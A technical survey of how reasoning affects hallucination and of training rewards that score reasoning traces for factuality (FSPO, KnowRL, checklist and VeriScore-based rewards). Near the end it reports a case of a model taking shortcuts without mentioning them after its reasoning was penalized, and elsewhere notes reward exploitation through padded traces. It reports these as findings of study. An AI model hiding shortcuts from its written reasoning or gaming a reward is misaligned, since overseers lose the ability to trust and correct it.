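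### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off avoids many of the differences between separate models, as in the recall experiments on Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) makes similar comparisons for long answers. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation.

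For tasks other than programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system extracts claims, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where possible. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. For programming tasks, it measures the share of responses that contain an invented package or function, or a similar error.

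The table gives hallucination rates without web search. Each cell shows the rate with thinking off, then on.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% → 46.9% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 92.8% → 83.8% | 50.3% → 41.2% | 71.8% → 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% → 33.5% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 36.8% → 32.2% | 58.8% → 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% → 55.7% | 90.1% → 88.6% | 89.0% → 88.1% | 67.8% → 74.6% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

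Thinking reduced the average rate for both OpenAI models. DeepSeek's average rose slightly, but only because it did worse at programming. In the other three subjects, its rate fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

The high rates are partly due to the benchmark's strict definition, which counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model cites a paper that does not support it. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, 28.1% of claims about research failed because of the reference itself, and 73.8% failed because the source did not support the content. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content judgments, in a sample of just over 120 claims.

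Web search lowered the average more than thinking did. Thinking lowered GPT-5.2's average by only 5 points, while adding web search lowered it from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with thinking and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions. They checked up to five claims from each response. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of unsupported claims, which is the number of claims multiplied by the hallucination rate.

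| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims extracted | Hallucination rate | Unsupported claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

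For GPT-5.2, most of the improvement came from going from no reasoning to a little. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of unsupported claims fell only slightly between low and high effort, but responses contained more claims, so the estimated number of unsupported claims rose by 19%.

The limit of five claims per response obscures part of this effect, because users read whole responses and, as Fan and colleagues note, models with stronger reasoning tend to write longer ones. If GPT-5.2's responses at high effort contained more than about 1.8 times as many claims as its responses without reasoning, they would contain more unsupported claims in total.

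To test when models decline to answer, Fan and colleagues asked them 350 short questions about very obscure or invented subjects. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with thinking on, while DeepSeek showed the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues had found that longer thinking made several models more willing to guess, so the effect seems to depend on the model. In the questions about art and research papers, models were more likely to invent details about real but little-known works than about invented ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model may retain traces of an obscure work, which give it some chance of guessing correctly.

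*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial grid worlds rather than factual recall. On its hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average hallucination rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.8% for a version marked "T", apparently for thinking. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 20.0% for the standard version and 17.9% for the "T" version.

Comparing a model's error rates with thinking on and off measures the effect of thinking, not of reasoning training. GPT-5.2 has the same training history in both modes, so any false statements that the training taught it, of the kind Atmakuru and Goyal describe, would be in the weights in both. The training could therefore have made the model less reliable even if its error rate is lower with thinking on.

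### Conflicting results in medicine

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven kinds of medical task. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best performers, accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

The researchers produced this effect with prompts, so it too reflects thinking rather than training. The tasks also depended heavily on inference, so the benefit may not carry over to simple recall. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge.

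*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports a difference in the opposite direction. On a set of difficult medical cases, models with explicit reasoning hallucinated 68.7% of the time, compared with 64.7% for models without it. But the two groups contained different models. The reasoning group ranged from OpenAI's o3 to HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialized medical model, so the 4-point gap could easily come from differences in size, developer or medical training. The prompting comparison is better controlled but addresses a narrower question.

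### Inventing tools after training on mathematics

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training more directly in *The Reasoning Trap*. They studied whether a model invents a tool, such as a program that looks up the current time, when it should say that it cannot help.

Their benchmark covers 296 tools, with two tasks for each. In one task, the user makes a request that requires the tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judges whether the response invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

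The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, which involve no tools. As the model's mathematics scores improved, it invented or misused tools more often in both tasks. Because the team tested the same model throughout training, this is better evidence that the training caused the errors than a comparison between released products would be. The result also fits Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics made models less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions.

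Yin and colleagues found a possible clue to the cause when they compared the model's internal activity before and after the mathematics training. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests involving tools. They did not include other tasks unrelated to mathematics in this comparison, so the change may not be specific to tools, and they acknowledge that the result does not establish a cause.

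They then compared two copies of the model, both trained to use tools on the same data with the same reward. Only one copy had to write a reasoning trace first.

| Model | No tool available | Irrelevant tool available | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

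Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step, but the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better. If it earned the extra reward by calling tools more readily, the same habit would lead it to call tools that did not exist. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints at which the two models had reached the same reward.

Turning on thinking also made the problem worse in released models, though by widely varying amounts. With no tool available, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. In this second task, the team's system prompt told reasoning models to think and then "conduct function calling", which may have encouraged them to use whatever tool they had.

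These requests have limited relevance to factual recall, because no model can recall the current time or today's weather. They test whether a model responds that it cannot answer, rather than whether training has changed its knowledge. Every request was also impossible to fulfill, so a model that refused to use any tool would get a perfect score.

Yin and colleagues took this into account when they tried to correct the trained model. Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate with no tool available only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected responses lowered it to 55.8%. The pairs also discouraged the model from refusing when it had the right tool, but its reward on the training task still fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

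A later result from OpenAI suggests that such behavior can become much rarer in a capable reasoning model. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to acknowledge the problem one-tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

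## Rewards and training data meant to keep reasoning factual

An outcome-only reward does not score the statements in a reasoning trace, so several teams have added a process reward that does. Some of these rewards depend on whether each sentence is true, others on the general quality of the reasoning. For long answers, one team checks the claims in the answer itself.

### FSPO: a score for each sentence

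Li and Ng call their method Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO). It needs training questions that come with evidence, such as the Wikipedia passages containing the answer. A verifier model compares each sentence of the trace with this evidence. The sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, as with "wait". The rollout's reward is then:

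reward = answer score + average sentence score

The answer score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO converts the reward into an advantage, A, as usual. FSPO then gives supported sentences an advantage of |A| and contradicted sentences −|A|, whether or not the final answer is right. Other sentences keep the rollout's advantage, A.

This puts the largest penalty where ordinary GRPO can do the most harm. When one rollout in eight is correct, GRPO gives each false sentence in that rollout an advantage of 2.65. If the rollout had the same advantage under FSPO, its false sentences would get −2.65. As a side effect, a true sentence gets more credit in a very bad rollout than in an average one.

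Li and Ng trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining several facts. On the mathematics problems, the models received only the ordinary reward for the answer. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
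| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning could account for part of these gains. All three models began below chance on HaluEval-QA, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the right format.

Li and Ng also trained the base Qwen model on the same data with ordinary GRPO, and with a version of GRPO that used the combined reward but not the sentence-level changes. FSPO did better than both on HaluEval-QA and MATH-500 throughout training, which is better evidence that scoring individual sentences helps. FSPO's traces were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO, and the verifier rated them as more factual.

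Adding factual questions improved HaluEval-QA scores up to 2,000 questions, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre, and mathematics scores fell at 8,000. Li and Ng did not report abstentions or use a test of obscure-fact recall such as SimpleQA.

### KnowRL: a score for the whole trace

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use GPT-4o-mini to split each trace into separate facts and check them against Wikipedia passages. Their reward has three parts:

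reward = format + correctness + share of facts supported

The format part of the reward is 1 or −1. The correctness part is 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the other parts are equal, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This requires p to be greater than two-thirds.

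Unlike FSPO, KnowRL gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A false statement lowers the rollout's score, but if that score is still above the group's average, training makes the false statement more probable along with the rest of the rollout.

The team trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models and tested them on 300 questions from each of several benchmarks. The table shows results for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, when trained with different parts of the reward. ChineseSimpleQA is a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA. The share of right answers can be calculated from the other two SimpleQA figures.

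| Reward | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: refused | ChineseSimpleQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% | 68.3% |
| Format | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% |
| Format and correctness | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% |
| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% |
| All three, but −1 for refusing | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% |

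The full method cut the error rate on SimpleQA by 20.3 percentage points by replacing wrong answers with refusals. The model answered five of 300 questions correctly both before and after training. Most of the reduction came from the reward for refusing, since errors returned to their original level when a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer.

The table gives little evidence that checking facts in the trace made answers more reliable. Adding the fact reward to the format reward raised the error rate on both benchmarks. Adding it to the format and correctness rewards lowered the error rate by 3 points (nine questions) on SimpleQA but raised it by 17 points on ChineseSimpleQA. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model scored higher with the format and fact rewards (47.5%) than with the format reward alone (39.4%), but it scored only 36.9% with all three rewards.

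Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with TruthRL's three-level reward, which does not score the reasoning trace. The resulting model got 61.0% of SimpleQA questions wrong, only 3.3 percentage points more than with KnowRL. When they sampled five answers per question, the difference was 2.5 points.

During KnowRL training, responses became much shorter and the share of supported facts in their reasoning traces rose. Ren and colleagues interpret this as the model learning the limits of its knowledge. But the fact reward depends on the share of supported facts, not their number, so a model can also raise it by making only a few safe statements.

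### A checklist for the reasoning

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, judge whether the reasoning is sound without checking each factual claim. They first had a language model extract facts from texts on agriculture, law and medicine and turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions. For each question, the language model also wrote a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, based on the scoring guides for Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. During training, a 7-billion-parameter judge compared each trace with the checklist. The reward was:

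- right answer: format + 6 + share of criteria met
- wrong answer: format only

The format part of the reward was at most 0.75. Requiring a correct answer proved important. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training with different versions of the reward.

| Reward | SeedBench (agriculture) | LawBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| No checklist | 61.6% | 38.0% | 75.9% |
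| Checklist also counts for wrong answers | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |
| Checklist without a reward for the answer | 43.5% | 36.9% | 66.9% |

In the last version, the model learned to write longer traces because they met more criteria, and the traces kept growing until the computers ran out of memory after about 500 steps. FSPO and KnowRL also reward the trace when the answer is wrong, but they compare it with evidence, which should make the reward harder to exploit this way.

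The checklist has little influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because a right answer earns at least 6 points and the checklist at most 1. A correct rollout with poor reasoning still gets nearly full credit. If all eight answers are right, the rollouts differ only in their checklist and format scores, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences. For example, if four rollouts meet 80% of the criteria and four meet 90%, with equal format scores, their advantages are −1 and 1.

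The experiments measured accuracy but did not count false statements in the traces. A trace could contain a false detail and still meet every criterion, so the accuracy gains do not show that the method prevents a model from learning falsehoods.

### Long answers and the temptation to say little

Questions that call for long answers, such as biographies, have no single reference answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested existing reasoning models on six sets of such questions. On average, sources supported 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, compared with 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's.

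To train a more factual model, they used VeriScore, an automatic system that extracts claims from an answer, searches the web and checks each claim against the results. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total, their reward is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

The first part measures precision, the share of claims that are supported, but adds 1 to the total number of claims. Chen and colleagues added the 1 only to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages a model from maximizing precision by making one safe claim. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while nine out of nine score 0.9. The second part rewards detail by counting supported claims, with diminishing returns.

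The preference part is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It discourages irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example traces and then used a version of GRPO. The table shows averages across the six sets. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's answers.

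| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
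| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues trained their main model with the precision and preference rewards and left out the detail reward. The larger problem in reinforcement learning was padding, which the preference reward reduced. Brevity was a smaller problem, since even the precision reward alone increased the number of supported claims. Answers lost detail after the initial fine-tuning, for which the team had kept the most precise of ten responses to each question. The fine-tuned model averaged only 17.5 supported claims.

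Another way to discourage short answers is to set an expected number of claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) evaluates long answers with VeriScore's combined score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the expected number, capped at 1. If the expected number is 20, an answer with a single true claim and no others scores about 0.10, while an answer with 15 true claims out of 20 scores 0.75. Chen and colleagues rejected this measure of recall because the expected number is partly arbitrary.

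The reward in training methods built for mathematics and code checks only the final answer. It does not penalize a false statement in the reasoning trace unless the statement affects the answer, so it can reinforce the statement when the answer is good.

### Scoring a retracted statement

Suppose a model answers the question of when Clara Schumann died with "1896", after a trace containing five statements:

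1. Clara Schumann was a German pianist.
2. She was married to Johannes Brahms.
3. No, her husband was Robert Schumann.
4. She was born in Vienna.
5. She died in 1896.

Statements 2 and 4 are false, and statement 3 retracts statement 2. Suppose the group contains seven other rollouts. One is correct and has five true statements. The other six are wrong, and each has four true statements and one false statement that the model does not retract. The table compares three simple rewards with FSPO. The penalties are 0.2 points per false statement.

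| Scoring rule | Reward for the example | Advantage of statement 2 (retracted) | Advantage of statement 4 (not retracted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Penalty for every false statement | 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Penalty for unretracted false statements | 0.8 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| FSPO | 1.2 | −0.73 | −0.73 |

Both penalties reduce the credit for the false statements, but the rollout's advantage stays positive, so training still reinforces those statements. The rule that penalizes every false statement would make the advantage negative in this group only if the penalty exceeded 0.75 points per statement, and the rollout would then lose more for its two errors than it gained for the right answer. FSPO avoids this problem by giving false sentences a negative advantage of their own.

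The two penalties also create different incentives to retract. If every false statement counts, the example scores 0.6 with or without statement 3, so the correction raises the score only if it leads to a better answer. If only unretracted statements count, the model can make any number of false claims without penalty, as long as it retracts them. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models learn retracted falsehoods about as strongly as unretracted ones, so this rule would leave much of the problem unsolved.

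If the model had also retracted statement 4, the trace would arguably be true as a whole, even though two of its parts would be false. Atmakuru and Goyal say it is unresolved how to score such traces. They warn that penalizing every false statement could suppress the exploration that makes reasoning effective. Such a penalty could hurt recall as well as mathematics, because listing candidate answers may help a model recognize the right one.

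A developer could limit the penalty to factual questions. FSPO's results offer some support for this, because mathematics scores rose when only the factual questions were scored sentence by sentence. A developer could also train the model to phrase candidate answers as questions. "Was her husband Brahms?" makes no false claim, so a fact checker could ignore it. But the question still links the two people, and none of these studies tested whether training on it would strengthen a false belief.

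### The cost and accuracy of checking

Before a system can check a reasoning trace, it has to determine what counts as a single claim. If the sentence "She was born in Vienna and died in 1896" gives the wrong birthplace but the correct date, a single score for the sentence would penalize both. Splitting the sentence into two claims avoids this but adds another step where the system can make mistakes.

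Detailed fact-checking is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore extracts an average of 23 claims from a 14-sentence response. Extracting and checking them takes about 100 seconds and about 60 calls to models or a search engine. At that rate, checking the more than five million rollouts used to train R1-Zero would have taken over 300 million calls.

Chen and colleagues cut the time to check a response from about two minutes to less than five seconds by running many steps at once. However, the models that checked the claims occupied 32 H100 GPUs, on top of the 40 used for training and generating responses. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that human checking costs $4 per response.

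In Atmakuru and Goyal's study, building each set of TriviaQA falsehoods cost about $35 and produced between 552 and 1,003 usable statements. They checked up to three claims per trace and discarded traces in which they found no false claim, so the cost was at most about 3.5 to 6.3 cents per trace. At that rate, checking all of the roughly 29,000 rollouts in one pass through their training questions would cost up to about $1,000 to $1,800, and checking every claim in them would cost more.

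Small error rates add up over a long trace. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its errors are independent, it has only a 36% chance of accepting all the true claims in a trace that contains 20 of them. *TinyV* (2025) proves that wrongly rejecting correct answers slows learning under GRPO. The proof concerns final answers, but wrongly rejecting true claims within a trace would also weaken the training signal.

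A checker can also reject a true statement because its sources do not mention it. KnowRL gives no credit for such statements, while FSPO treats them as neutral. When Ren and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the checker instead of GPT-4o-mini, the trained model got 64.3% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 57.7%.

A model may also learn to satisfy the checker without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models for training and evaluation, but both sets followed the same VeriScore procedure. The researchers did not have people check the results.

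### Google's warning about penalizing reasoning

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

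The finding applies only partly to false statements. A shortcut does harm whether or not the model mentions it, so removing the mention only hides the problem. A false statement is itself part of the problem, because training can reinforce it. If a model stops writing that Clara Schumann was born in Vienna, training has one less falsehood to reinforce, even if the model still tends to answer Vienna when asked where she was born.

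But the penalty could also hide errors in a model's knowledge. The model might rely on a mistaken fact without writing it down, or guess an answer without supporting it. Its traces would then look more factual while its knowledge stayed the same, and developers would find it harder to see why it made a mistake. Li and Ng, and Ren and colleagues, both report higher factuality scores for new traces, but those scores can't rule this out. To find out, researchers would have to test the model separately on the facts it no longer mentions.

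### Methods that do not penalize the trace

Developers could also change the training so that it reinforces fewer false statements. The table compares several options with the process rewards. "Learned falsehoods", which Atmakuru and Goyal measured, are false statements that a model comes to favor because training rewarded them.

| Method | What the developer must check | Effect on the trace | Tested against learned falsehoods? |
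|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | Every sentence in the trace | Discourages false sentences | No |
| KnowRL | Every fact in the trace | Lowers the whole rollout's score | No |
| Checklist reward | Quality of the reasoning | Favors traces that meet the criteria | No |
| Reward for long answers | Every claim in the answer | No direct effect | No |
| KL penalty | Only the final answer | Limits change in general | Yes, with a small reduction |
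| Recall training without reasoning | Only the final answer | Removes the trace | No |
| Reinforcing only clean correct traces | Every fact in correct traces | Favors traces without false statements | No |
| Search | Only the final answer | Adds retrieved information | No |

Training a model to recall facts without reasoning is the simplest option, because it needs no fact checker and produces no reasoning trace for training to reinforce. Yang, Zang and colleagues improved recall this way but did not measure whether the model also learned falsehoods.

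Filtering would keep the trace but reinforce only rollouts that reach a correct answer without false statements. *Thinking to Recall* estimated that selecting these clean traces would modestly improve accuracy, but did not train a model on them. Clean traces may be rare. In Atmakuru and Goyal's study, Qwen3-14B had the lowest rate of false sentences on TriviaQA, at 27%, and its traces averaged 13 sentences. If errors were independent, fewer than 2% of its traces with correct answers would be clean. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be higher, but a strict filter could still discard most of the training data.

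Filtering may also work better within GRPO than in fine-tuning on successful attempts alone. In a controlled experiment that did not involve recall, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that such fine-tuning produced many more invalid steps than reinforcement learning, which also used failed attempts. A filter favors some kinds of written reasoning over others, so it could still lead a model to leave false beliefs out of its written reasoning even when they affect its answer.

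A less drastic version would keep every correct rollout but set the advantage of its false sentences to zero. Training would then neither reward nor punish those sentences directly, so the model could still explore. This would need the same fact checking as FSPO, and none of these studies tested it.

Search lets a model replace an uncertain memory with information from a document. Fan and colleagues found that it reduced unsupported claims more than thinking did, but they tested models that were already trained. Ren and colleagues object that repeated searches slow down long reasoning, and Chen and colleagues leave training with search for long answers to future work. A model with search can still write a false statement before it looks anything up, and a reward based only on the final answer can reinforce that statement if the answer is right.
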